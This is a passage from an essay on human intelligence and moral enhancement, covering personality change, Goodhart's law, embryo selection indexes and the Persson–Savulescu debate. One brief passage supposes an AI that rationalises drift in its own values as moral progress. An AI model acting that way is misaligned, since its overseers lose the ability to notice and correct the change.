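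Cases like this have led many ethicists to treat personality change as an established effect of stimulation. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few studies that had collected evidence for it. The Dutch case does suggest a safeguard for implants, because the doctors could return the patient to his earlier state and let him decide in that state, which nobody could do for a genetically enhanced child.

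### What power does to people

Even an enhancement that left people's motives unchanged might put them in positions that tested those motives. The idea that power corrupts has plenty of historical support, but some of the best-known experiments on it have not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, apparently because of their roles. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used the study's archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

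A milder claim is that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked students to recall either having power or being under someone else's, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the rest. But Ebersole and colleagues (2016) did not reproduce the effect when they repeated the experiment for *Many Labs 3*, a project with about 2,700 students and 737 people online.

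In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had participants play a game for real money in which leaders could pay themselves more by reducing their group's total. In a first experiment with 478 people, leaders took more when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. In a second, with 240 people, those who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. A laboratory game is a poor substitute for running a country or an AI company, and the result needs more replication. If it holds, choosing honest people for enhancement would delay corruption more than prevent it.

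### Whether moral change is drift or progress

The definition of drift awkwardly includes our rejection of slavery, since most slave owners of 1700 would have disagreed with it. *Value drift threat models* similarly notes that an AI that noticed its values changing might call the change correct moral reasoning, just as we do with abolition. An enhanced person might say the same about a change that everyone else found horrifying.

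Calling abolition progress because slavery is wrong assumes the answer. One way to avoid this is to look at how the change came about. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, and those people were left out of their society's agreement that slavery was acceptable. If we count the views of slaves as well as owners, it is no longer obvious that the society of 1700 would have rejected abolition.

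Other changes look much worse by this test. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006. Among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis, the share with extreme anti-Semitic views was two to three times as high as in the whole population. Without any change to these people's genes or intelligence, schools and propaganda that suppressed every reply had given them views that lasted for half a century.

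Judging the process is not completely neutral either, because it assumes that evidence matters and that the people affected should have a say. Someone who believed above all in obedience to authority could reject both assumptions. But people who disagree about a moral question can often agree that lies and threats are a bad way to settle it. If an enhanced person's values had changed, others could also apply the test to her by asking whether she reached the new view by honest argument, whether she gained from it, and whether other enhanced people with different interests came to agree with her.

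Even honest reflection can leave out things of value. The essay on drift observes that moral philosophers have to justify everything, and often end up describing a good world with no fun in it. An enhanced person who reasoned carefully about the future might likewise leave out whatever she found hard to defend.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that concern for outsiders spreads mainly where people are safe and prosperous, and shrinks when they feel threatened. If they are right, the values of enhanced people will depend a good deal on how the rest of society treats them. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects arguments against enhancement, including some its author doesn't accept. One is that persecution could make enhanced people selfish or reckless. Another is that society's usual ways of teaching values might work badly on children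 unlike any before them, because parents and teachers would find it harder to understand them, notice their mistakes or give them suitable friends.

### A brain joined to a computer

The argument from inheritance is weakest for methods that add something other than human biology. Brain implants are a mixed case. They add hardware, but an implant that linked distant parts of one person's brain would still leave all the thinking to human neurons. As *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* explains, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Surgeons can't simply add more electrodes, because electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

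An implant that connected the brain to a computer would be different. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would help much with creative thinking, because programmers don't know what code would be useful to a brain. A capable AI might learn what helps, but then the person's inherited values would guide only her half of the partnership. If the AI chose ten plans to show her, for example, her values would affect only which of those ten she picked. As the AI improved, it would do more of the thinking, until her approval was a formality. The same could happen with an AI on a screen, though an implant might make it harder for her to tell which thoughts were her own.

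She could at least switch the computer off now and then and review her decisions without it, as the Dutch patient did. This would work less well over time, because her brain would adapt to the implant and she might no longer understand her earlier reasoning when it was off.

### An emulated brain

In Benson-Tilsen's judgement, whole brain emulation is likely to cause the most value drift. One good reason he gives is that the structures beneath the cortex, which do much to determine what a person wants, vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately would take substantially more work. An early emulation might therefore have a good copy of the parts used to solve problems but a poor copy of the parts that determine what the person cares about. If Byrnes is right that compassion depends on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a mistake in copying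 them could be disastrous and hard to notice.

The other reason is that engineers would have to fill gaps in their knowledge by trial and error. Neuroscientists understand the fast processes in a neuron, which take less than a second, much better than the slow ones, which take more than five seconds and matter for thinking. If the engineers kept whichever settings made the copy talk sensibly and do well on tests, the settings would suit those measures. The copy's motives would then come partly from trial and error, as a trained network's do, rather than from a human childhood.

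An emulation could also go through many more steps than a biological person, but the project could keep an unaltered copy of the first version, which Gandhi could not do, and ask it to judge every later one. This would keep the standard from shifting at each step, provided the first version was a faithful copy of the original person and could understand what it was judging. Both conditions might fail, and the second would become less likely to hold with every improvement.

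### How enhanced people might regard everyone else

Enhanced people could keep all their old values and still treat the unenhanced badly. Most people today value kindness and also accept experiments on mice, because they think mice matter less than people. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2013) worries that radically enhanced beings might similarly have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and so be justified in sacrificing some of us for a great enough benefit to themselves. He thinks we should avoid creating such beings, because the losses to unenhanced people would be serious.

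In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan had disagreed with the main premise, arguing that moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons is a person, and all persons have the same basic status, however well they reason. A professor doesn't have a greater right to life than someone who left school at 14. But Buchanan's argument concerns what enhanced people would be entitled to do, and they might believe they were superior anyway, as aristocrats did for centuries.

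Buchanan also raised a problem that could arise even if enhanced people felt no contempt for the unenhanced. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), he and his co-authors Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler compare social life to a card game. If the adults at a party choose bridge, the small children can't play, though nobody wishes them harm. Similarly, a society's work, laws and technology suit people with certain abilities. If enhanced people designed these for one another, everyone else might be unable to take part.

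A second experiment, reported in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), compared groups of students separated by measured intelligence with mixed groups. Overall cooperation was higher in the mixed groups, where lower-scoring students earned more than they did among themselves. Higher-scoring students earned less and used harsher strategies than they did with one another. The researchers attribute the harsher strategies to lower-scoring students' more frequent mistakes, which make it more profitable to be less forgiving with them. Mixing therefore benefited the group as a whole but gave higher-scoring students a financial reason to prefer playing among themselves. The gap between enhanced and unenhanced people could be far wider than any gap among university students.

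Barnett is more optimistic in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expects that genetically engineered people would eventually surpass others in intelligence, persuasion and the ability to deceive, but would mostly work within existing institutions rather than try to overthrow them. This seems likely while they are few and grow up with unenhanced parents and friends whom they love. It is less certain for their grandchildren, who might hardly know any unenhanced people.

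The values of unenhanced people could also change. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, people who saw no way to influence the enhanced might stop believing they had any say in the future, and might stop caring about it. They would then be less likely to insist on laws against dangerous technology, including AI.

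## Choosing a trait to optimise when only some traits can be measured

A laboratory that chooses among embryos has to rank them, so someone has to decide what makes one embryo better than another, even if the project's aim is to leave human character as it is. Animal and plant breeders have dealt with the same problem for about ninety years, and their standard formula separates what geneticists can find out from what someone has to decide.

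### The selection index

A pig farmer may want large litters and heavy piglets, but the sow with the largest litters may have the lightest young. Smith (1936) found a way to combine several traits into one number for selecting plants, and Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, extended it to animals. According to a review by Lin (1978), Hazel also defined an animal's total worth, H, as a weighted sum:

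H = a<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>g<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub>

Each g is the animal's genetic value for one trait, which means the combined average effect of its genes on that trait. Each a is the worth of one unit of the trait. Breeders can't observe genetic values directly, because an animal's weight also depends on its food and its luck. They therefore rank animals by an index of things they can measure:

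I = b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + b<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Each x is a measurement and each b is the weight the breeder gives it. The best weights are those that make the index correlate as closely as possible with total worth. Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, in *Multiple Trait Selection*, show that this happens when Pb = Ga, which gives

b = P<sup>−1</sup>Ga.

Here b lists the weights and a lists the worth of each trait. P is a table of how much each measurement varies and how much each pair varies together, and G is the equivalent table for the genetic values. Multiplying G by a shows how much each measurement varies together with total worth. Multiplying the result by the inverse of P corrects for noise and avoids double-counting where measurements overlap.

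Breeders estimate P and G from records of animals and their relatives, and more records give better estimates. But no amount of genetic data can determine the weights in a. In pig breeding, these weights are usually economic. *Genetic strategies for enhancing litter size and birth weight uniformity in piglets* values each trait by the change in profit when that trait rises by one unit and the others stay the same. *Bayesian Multi-Trait Analysis Reveals a Useful Tool to Increase Oil Concentration* tries three sets of weights for jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. One set values all the traits equally, another counts oil double, and the third weights oil at four and seed weight at two.

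Some breeders have tried to avoid choosing a value for each trait. Beavis and colleagues describe an index that adds up each animal's rank on every trait, and another in which the breeder states how much each trait should improve. But adding up ranks treats all the traits as equally important, and someone still has to choose the desired improvements. A breeder can also require one trait to stay constant while the others improve, but this has the same result as giving that trait a particular value, which can be calculated from the equations.

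A fertility clinic would use DNA to assess embryos, whereas a farmer uses scales to assess animals, but the clinic would still need *a*, the list of weights given to each trait. Children have no market price, so the clinic could not calculate *a* from profits. Ranking embryos by predicted IQ alone would give IQ a weight of one and every other trait a weight of zero, including kindness and health, which few parents would say are worth nothing.

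A trait that people value highly can still get little weight if its heritability is low. When traits are unrelated and the breeder measures each in standard deviations, the formula weights each trait by its worth multiplied by its heritability. If two traits matter equally but one has a heritability of 60% and the other 20%, the first gets three times the weight, because selecting on it achieves more. Poor measurement also lowers a trait's weight, because noise reduces the share of the measured variation that comes from genes.

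### Side effects on traits left out

If the genetic influences on two traits vary together, selecting for one also changes the other. Breeders call this a correlated response. *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data* (2019) gives two possible causes. The same variant may affect both traits, or variants that affect different traits may tend to be inherited together.

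Suppose intelligence and patience had a genetic correlation of −0.2. If a laboratory raised the average genetic value for intelligence by three standard deviations, the expected fall in the average genetic value for patience would be 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 standard deviations. If genes accounted for half the variation in patience, the trait itself would fall by 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42 standard deviations.

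The laboratory could prevent the fall by adding patience to its index. If it knew every genetic value exactly, it could rank embryos by intelligence plus 0.2 times patience, which is uncorrelated with patience. The same amount of selection would then raise intelligence by 3 × √(1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup>), or 2.94 standard deviations, only 2% less than selecting for intelligence alone. Improving both traits equally would reduce the gain in intelligence much more, as the table shows.

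| What the laboratory selects for | Change in intelligence | Change in patience |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Intelligence, with patience held constant | +2.9 | 0 |
| Both traits, valued equally | +1.9 | +1.9 |

Protecting patience sacrifices little of the gain in intelligence only if the laboratory can measure patience well. Suppose its score for patience had a correlation of only one third with the true genetic value, and that the score's errors were unrelated to intelligence. To hold patience constant, the laboratory would have to give the score a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and so would select partly for those errors. The gain in intelligence would fall to about 2.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain would be about 1.3.

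Without a polygenic score for patience, the laboratory couldn't protect it. It also couldn't tell whether patience needed protecting, because geneticists can estimate a genetic correlation only if they have measured both traits. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, lists this among the dangers of his own proposal. He suggests that wisdom and kindness may be too hard to measure for anyone to build a polygenic score for them, and that they will decline if the variants that raise intelligence also lower them.

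An unmeasured trait could also improve. Breeders often select for a trait that is easy to measure in order to change one that is harder to measure. If wisdom and IQ had a positive genetic correlation, selecting for IQ would make people somewhat wiser without anyone measuring wisdom in an embryo.

### Hens and foxes

Animal breeding shows that leaving something out of the objective can matter a lot. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs ignores how each hen affects the others, and so may select a bully that lays well because she gets more of the food.

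Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead housed each male's daughters in a shared cage and selected or rejected the family as a unit. Between the second and sixth generations, annual deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen originally placed in the cages. Most of this increase came from hens living about twice as long, though they also laid about 30% more eggs per day.

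By the sixth generation, Muir's selected hens died no more often in shared cages than his unselected hens did in single cages, which is hard to explain unless selection had made them much less dangerous to each other. Better conditions in later years could still account for part of the improvement, because he kept no unselected hens in shared cages for a direct comparison.

Muir's comparison line in this experiment was unselected, although retellings sometimes describe it as a line of hens that he selected individually and that began killing each other. He compared the two methods more directly in a 2005 experiment with Japanese quail. Selecting birds for their own growth led to more deaths and did not make them heavier, while a method that also counted each bird's effect on its cage-mates increased their weight.

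An IQ test also measures people individually, so it doesn't capture whether a researcher makes her colleagues better or steals their ideas. Nobody knows whether the genetic variants that raise IQ affect how people treat colleagues, but if they do, a project that selected on IQ alone would have no way to correct the effect.

The best-known evidence that selection for one behaviour changes other traits comes from foxes. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents only by how calmly they reacted to people. Within a few decades, most of the cubs sought human contact and behaved much like dogs. His successor, Lyudmila Trut, reported in 1999 that some also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears. About 12% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the forehead, compared with less than 1% of ordinary farm foxes.

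Lord, Larson and colleagues disputed this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence of white patches and friendly behaviour there long before the experiment. Some of the changes could therefore have come from earlier breeding, or from chance in a small population. Popular accounts often mention floppy ears, but these were very rare in both tame and ordinary foxes in Trut's own figures. Trut and her colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were not comparable to Belyaev's.

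The experiment is still good evidence that selection can change behaviour quickly, but much weaker evidence that selecting for one trait brings a set of unrelated changes.

### The genetic correlations of intelligence

Geneticists can estimate genetic correlations in humans without breeding experiments. They compare the estimated effects of variants across the genome on two traits, and the estimates for each trait can come from studies of different people. Savage and colleagues, who combined data from 269,867 people for a 2018 paper in *Nature Genetics*, found that variants associated with higher intelligence tended to go with lower risks of schizophrenia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Alzheimer's disease, but a higher risk of autism. Parents would welcome most of these side effects, but the correlations are modest, at roughly −0.2 for schizophrenia.

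Years of schooling are much easier to record than intelligence, so geneticists sometimes use them as a substitute. In *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, Demange and colleagues (2021) took genetic variants' associations with schooling and removed the part they could explain by performance on cognitive tests. The remainder accounted for 57% of the genetic variance in schooling, so if a laboratory selected for schooling, more than half of the genetic variance it selected on would reflect something other than intelligence.

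This remainder was associated with certain personality traits, such as openness to experience, and with less risky behaviour. It was also associated with higher risks of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some other psychiatric conditions, whereas higher test performance was associated with a lower risk of schizophrenia. Choosing which of two measures to optimise could therefore affect whether schizophrenia risk rises or falls, even though both seem to measure cleverness.

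In a 2024 study of more than 10,000 children in England and Wales, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Malanchini and colleagues found that the genetic influences Demange and colleagues had separated from test performance became more strongly linked to school results between the ages of 7 and 16. Comparisons within families suggested that differences between homes did not fully explain this. So at least some of these genetic variants probably affect the child, and a laboratory that selected for schooling would get their effects too.

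Other genetic correlations may partly reflect who has children with whom, rather than genes that affect both traits. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, Border and colleagues pointed out that a trait in one partner is often correlated with a different trait in the other. If tall people tended to marry educated people, their children would inherit variants for both height and schooling, and the two traits would be genetically correlated even if no gene affected both. Border and colleagues found that this could account for a substantial part of many published estimates. Selecting among one couple's embryos would then have smaller side effects on other traits than the estimates imply, because embryos inherit variants on different chromosomes independently.

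The known correlations give little reason to expect that modest selection for intelligence would damage character. Their main weakness is that they cover only what researchers have measured in very large numbers of people. That includes diagnoses, years of schooling and answers to short questionnaires, but not judgement in a crisis or honesty when nobody is looking.

Many parents who selected for intelligence would also select against autism, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. One commenter in an online discussion of enhancement worried that this would leave the average child better off but make the most original people rarer, since many of the most creative people he knew had such conditions in their families. His evidence is only anecdotal, but parents could not use any current polygenic score to protect originality. Benson-Tilsen similarly suspects that polygenic scores would tend to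 disfavour unusual people, because studies that add up average effects mostly miss them.

### Goodhart's law

A score that is good for comparing people may stop being good once a laboratory uses it to choose them. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. People usually express his law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and selection for IQ could involve all of them.

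Every polygenic score contains some error, so the embryo with the highest score will usually have both good variants and an error in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and argue that no imperfect measure can avoid it. This is why selecting for a ten standard deviation increase in a score with an R² of 12% should raise IQ by only about 3.5 standard deviations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to deal with. Anyone who knows the size of the error can lower their expectations accordingly, and the embryo with the highest score is still the best choice.

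Extremal Goodhart is more worrying because the link between score and trait breaks down outside the range in which researchers observed it. Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Benson-Tilsen takes his case as a warning about extreme traits, although Wadlow's height came from a hormonal disorder rather than an unusual set of ordinary variants. Any 50 of the variants that increase height may be harmless together, because the heart can supply a body a few centimetres taller, but a thousand might be fatal. Benson-Tilsen lists several similar problems that could affect a brain, including poor blood flow, too little room in the skull, and too few connections between its two halves.

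No study of ordinary people can rule this out. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who is sceptical of enhancement, notes that however many people geneticists recruit, only a handful will be far out in the tails of the distribution. Scores are also based only on people who lived long enough to take part. If some combination of variants always killed an embryo, nobody in the data would have it, and the score could not reflect the danger.

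El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether heavy optimisation becomes useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. Small errors in thousands of estimated genetic effects should add up to something close to a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare. A problem such as a failure of blood supply would be more dangerous, because it might affect few genomes but ruin the result when it did.

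Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what causes the trait. For example, editing a DNA marker that has no effect of its own would raise the score without raising intelligence. Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal" only for interventions such as editing, and count a mistake about markers during selection as a source of regressional or extremal error. Such a mistake could matter after many rounds of genetic shuffling in a laboratory, because the shuffling would separate some markers from the active variants next to them and make the score less accurate as selection continued.

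Finally, people may game the score, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. In their example, a colonial government in India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A screening company profits from impressive predictions, and its customers must wait about 20 years to check them. It could try several scoring methods and advertise whichever gave the largest predicted gain. Outright fraud is also possible. Benson-Tilsen mentions fertility doctors who apparently used their own sperm to father large numbers of children without the parents' consent.

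Parents could distort the score without being dishonest. If the best schools chose pupils by IQ, families would pay for coaching. Geneticists would then use the coached results to build the next score, which would give some weight to variants that were merely common in families who could afford a tutor.

Even a score that predicted IQ perfectly would be an imperfect guide to how well someone will work, because IQ is itself a proxy. Someone with an IQ of 130 may well be a better doctor or engineer than someone with an IQ of 100, but further increases may not bring the same benefit. If IQ predicts good work partly because clever people usually have other useful qualities, selecting for IQ without those qualities will improve work by less than the correlation would lead us to expect.

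### Intelligence without wisdom

Some critics think that raising IQ alone would make the world more dangerous. They argue that humanity can already build things that might destroy it, but lacks the wisdom to use them well or leave them alone. If enhancement raises technical ability without raising wisdom, people will invent dangerous things sooner and be no better prepared for them. The critics compare this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without an adult's self-control.

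The critics add that high intelligence doesn't seem to produce much wisdom. If IQ scores worldwide followed the usual distribution, about 11 million people would score above 145. The true number is probably lower, because test-makers set the scale using people in rich, healthy countries. Very few people with scores that high work on reducing the risk from AI. The critics conclude that good judgement about what matters has little to do with IQ.

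Benson-Tilsen replies that intelligence helps with most hard problems, including those that call for wisdom. He classes wisdom with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organising large groups, all of which seem to require high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ can help people who have those other traits achieve more. Intelligence and hard work can also partly make up for a lack of them, though Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a poor substitute.

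This reply makes it likely that enhanced people would be wiser than people are now, but not necessarily wise enough. Suppose wisdom had a genetic correlation of +0.3 with intelligence. Raising the genetic value for intelligence by three standard deviations would then raise the genetic value for wisdom by 0.9. People would be wiser, but the gap between their intelligence and their wisdom would grow by 2.1 standard deviations. If the danger depends on that gap, as it does for the child with an adult's strength, enhancement would still increase the danger.

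Raising IQ would also make people with both high IQ and wisdom much more common. If the two traits are unrelated, about one person in 33,000 is at least three standard deviations above the mean in IQ and two above it in wisdom. In a group whose average IQ was three standard deviations higher, the figure would be about one in 88. A project with 10,000 enhanced people could therefore expect more than a hundred of them, but also just as many who were equally clever and at least two standard deviations below the mean in wisdom. The benefit depends on whether the wise can restrain the reckless. They might do so where progress requires a large institution that they help to run, but not where one reckless person can do the damage alone.

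Benson-Tilsen also thinks wisdom might be measurable and has begun to consider how. At $200 per careful assessment, testing 500,000 people would cost $100 million, far less than AI companies spend on data centres. It would be harder to decide what counts as a wise answer. The test's designers would build their own view of wisdom into the index, and test-takers could learn to sound wise. Some of his readers also doubt that researchers could collect the data in time. They think wisdom is easier to teach than intelligence but harder to raise genetically, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that better ideas and upbringing could make intelligent people wiser.

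His remaining reply is that geneticists could learn what a high score does before any enhanced children are born, by studying living people who have very high scores by chance. This would partly get around the lack of a cheap test for wisdom, because researchers could interview a few hundred people at length and question their friends and colleagues, which they couldn't do for half a million. If people with high scores turned out to be unusually cold or reckless, researchers would find out before the project created anyone.

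The size of the database limits how extreme the scores in such a study can be. Among 500,000 people, about 675 would have a score more than three standard deviations above the mean, 16 would be more than four above it, and probably nobody would be more than five above it. The proposals for very large gains involve scores ten standard deviations above the mean. A laboratory that went no higher than four would create people whose scores researchers had already seen in living adults. With an R² of 12%, a score four standard deviations above the mean would give children of average parents a gain of about 21 IQ points.

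## Optimising for good character

An enhancement project that might make people clever but reckless could also try to improve their motives. Philosophers have debated this kind of moral enhancement since 2008, mostly without AI in mind. It may be worth attempting, but anyone who tries it has to say which motives are better, which makes the question of what to aim at harder to avoid.

### Why cleverer people might need better motives

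Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out the best-known argument for moral enhancement in 2008. They summarised it in five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes before criticising them:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress makes it possible for small groups, or even one person, to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
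3. A large population is bound to include a few people immoral enough to do this, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Nobody can yet enhance people morally to the extent required, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement is available.

They also held that moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective form of it.

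To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people could build a weapon that would kill millions, and one in 100,000 of them would want to use it. On average there would be ten would-be killers, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. If cognitive enhancement doubled the number of people able to build the weapon, the average would rise to 20. If moral enhancement instead reformed nine in ten of the would-be killers among the original million, the average would fall to one, and the chance of having none would rise to 37%. If it reformed 99 in 100, that chance would be about 90%.

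Harris objects that Persson and Savulescu treat even one malevolent person as an unacceptable risk, but moral enhancement could at best reduce malevolence. In the example, reducing malevolence still helps a lot, but only a very effective treatment makes people reasonably safe. The treatment would also have to reach the people who least wanted it, which explains why Persson and Savulescu considered making it compulsory.

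Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that ordinary motives are no longer good enough. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Human morality suits those conditions, so people care strongly about members of their own group and much less about everyone else. If they are right, the motives that advocates of enhancement hope to preserve have this weakness.

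Harris calls the first claim absurd. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, probably saving them all within minutes. Smallpox vaccination has saved millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, whereas hardly anyone will have the chance to save several people today. A life depends on many conditions, and a killer has to remove only one. Their reply is stronger than Harris's objection, though their argument needs only the narrower claim that some weapons spread faster than the defences against them.

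Harris's other objections are stronger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots, and points out that kindness doesn't prevent accidents. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient. Harris also thinks that if cognitive enhancement were held back, many people would die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that holding it back could delay moral enhancement, which requires much new science.

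Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting, and ask why society can't pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together. But unless someone deliberately changes the order, cognitive enhancement is likely to come first, because companies already sell embryo scores for intelligence, while geneticists can predict very little about anyone's kindness.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's deeper objection is that virtue depends on the freedom to do wrong. God describes this freedom in Milton's *Paradise Lost* when he says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that a person who knows what is good still has to choose it, and that someone who can't choose otherwise deserves no credit. He would rather improve people's reasoning and education, which give them better grounds for choosing well and leave the choice to them.

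Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then someone who acts well because of moral enhancement is as free as someone who acts well because of a good upbringing. If instead we are free only because nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment can fully determine them either, and we keep the freedom to fall. A morally enhanced person would find cruelty impossible only in the sense that a kind person does now.

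The philosopher Douglas argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that if Milton's line means only that humans have the capacity to be good, it gives no reason to reject help in using that capacity. Harris himself admits that people often fail to use it.

These replies work for treatments that change what people want, but not for a device that only blocks actions. Savulescu and Persson imagined such a device, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any that would be morally atrocious. In *Enharrisment*, they agree that the machine would undermine freedom and say that it isn't moral enhancement as they understand it, though they think protecting victims might justify it. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that a person under such restraint might keep every immoral motive she had. AI developers face the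 same distinction between a model disposed to behave well and one that a filter stops from misbehaving.

The debate also exposed an ambiguity in the term "moral enhancement" that matters more for enhancement than freedom does. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes improving someone's morality from making her more motivated to be moral. An inquisitor who sincerely believed that burning heretics saved souls would burn more of them if a treatment cured his weakness of will. Strengthening people's conscience is safe only if their moral beliefs are already fairly good. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) partly agree, holding that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning and can't replace it.

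### Weakening motives that almost everyone condemns

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, tries to define moral enhancement without an agreed account of goodness. He says that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He admits that people disagree about which motives are good, with some favouring correct reasoning and others sympathy. The right motives also depend on the person and her role. A judge should follow the law, for example, while a parent should act from love, and someone already overwhelmed by sympathy doesn't need more of it.

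Douglas looks for emotions that are bad on almost any view, or that get in the way of whatever the good motives turn out to be. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and an impulse towards violent aggression. Racial aversion can bias someone who is trying to reason fairly, and it can stop her from feeling sympathy. Weakening it should therefore appeal to people who disagree about whether reason or sympathy matters more.

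Weakening bad motives is a better approach than trying to describe a perfect character, because people agree much more about cruelty than about goodness. But it still requires judgement. Douglas says that aggression may be needed when one person attacks another in the street. Anyone who weakens aggression has to weigh the fights this would prevent against the times it would stop someone from rescuing a victim. Douglas's formula also requires this weighing, because it compares whole sets of motives, much as a breeder's selection index combines traits.

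Harris doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. Racial prejudice usually includes false beliefs, so he thinks education is the natural remedy. Some strong aversions are also part of good character. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he asks whether people could have proper moral feelings if they felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured a person they loved.

Persson and Savulescu answer that people who know racism is false can still have xenophobic reactions, and that such reactions led to mass violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They want to go further than Douglas and strengthen two motives, altruism and a sense of justice. Harris had warned that biological treatment might weaken family ties. They reply that it would to some extent, and that this would be welcome where those ties produce nepotism. Many parents would disagree about how much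 partiality to their own children is too much. Persson and Savulescu also believe that women are on average more altruistic than men, and suggest making men more like those men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. These proposals would give a laboratory a definite target, though a controversial one.

### What a serotonin drug did

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010). The researchers gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain, and compared its effects with those of a placebo and a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The sample was 24 men from Cambridge with an average age of 25.6, according to *Key Study 1 (Agonist)*, a student guide from Save My Exams.

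The volunteers judged imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to push someone in front of a train to save five others. On citalopram they were more likely to say that the harmful act was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers. The effect on moral judgement was weaker in people with less empathy, who might seem to need the drug more.

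Later results have been mixed. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) replaced imaginary dilemmas with real choices, in which people could earn money by letting themselves or a stranger receive painful electric shocks. Citalopram made people less willing to inflict shocks on either themselves or the stranger. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced the extra concern most people showed for the stranger.

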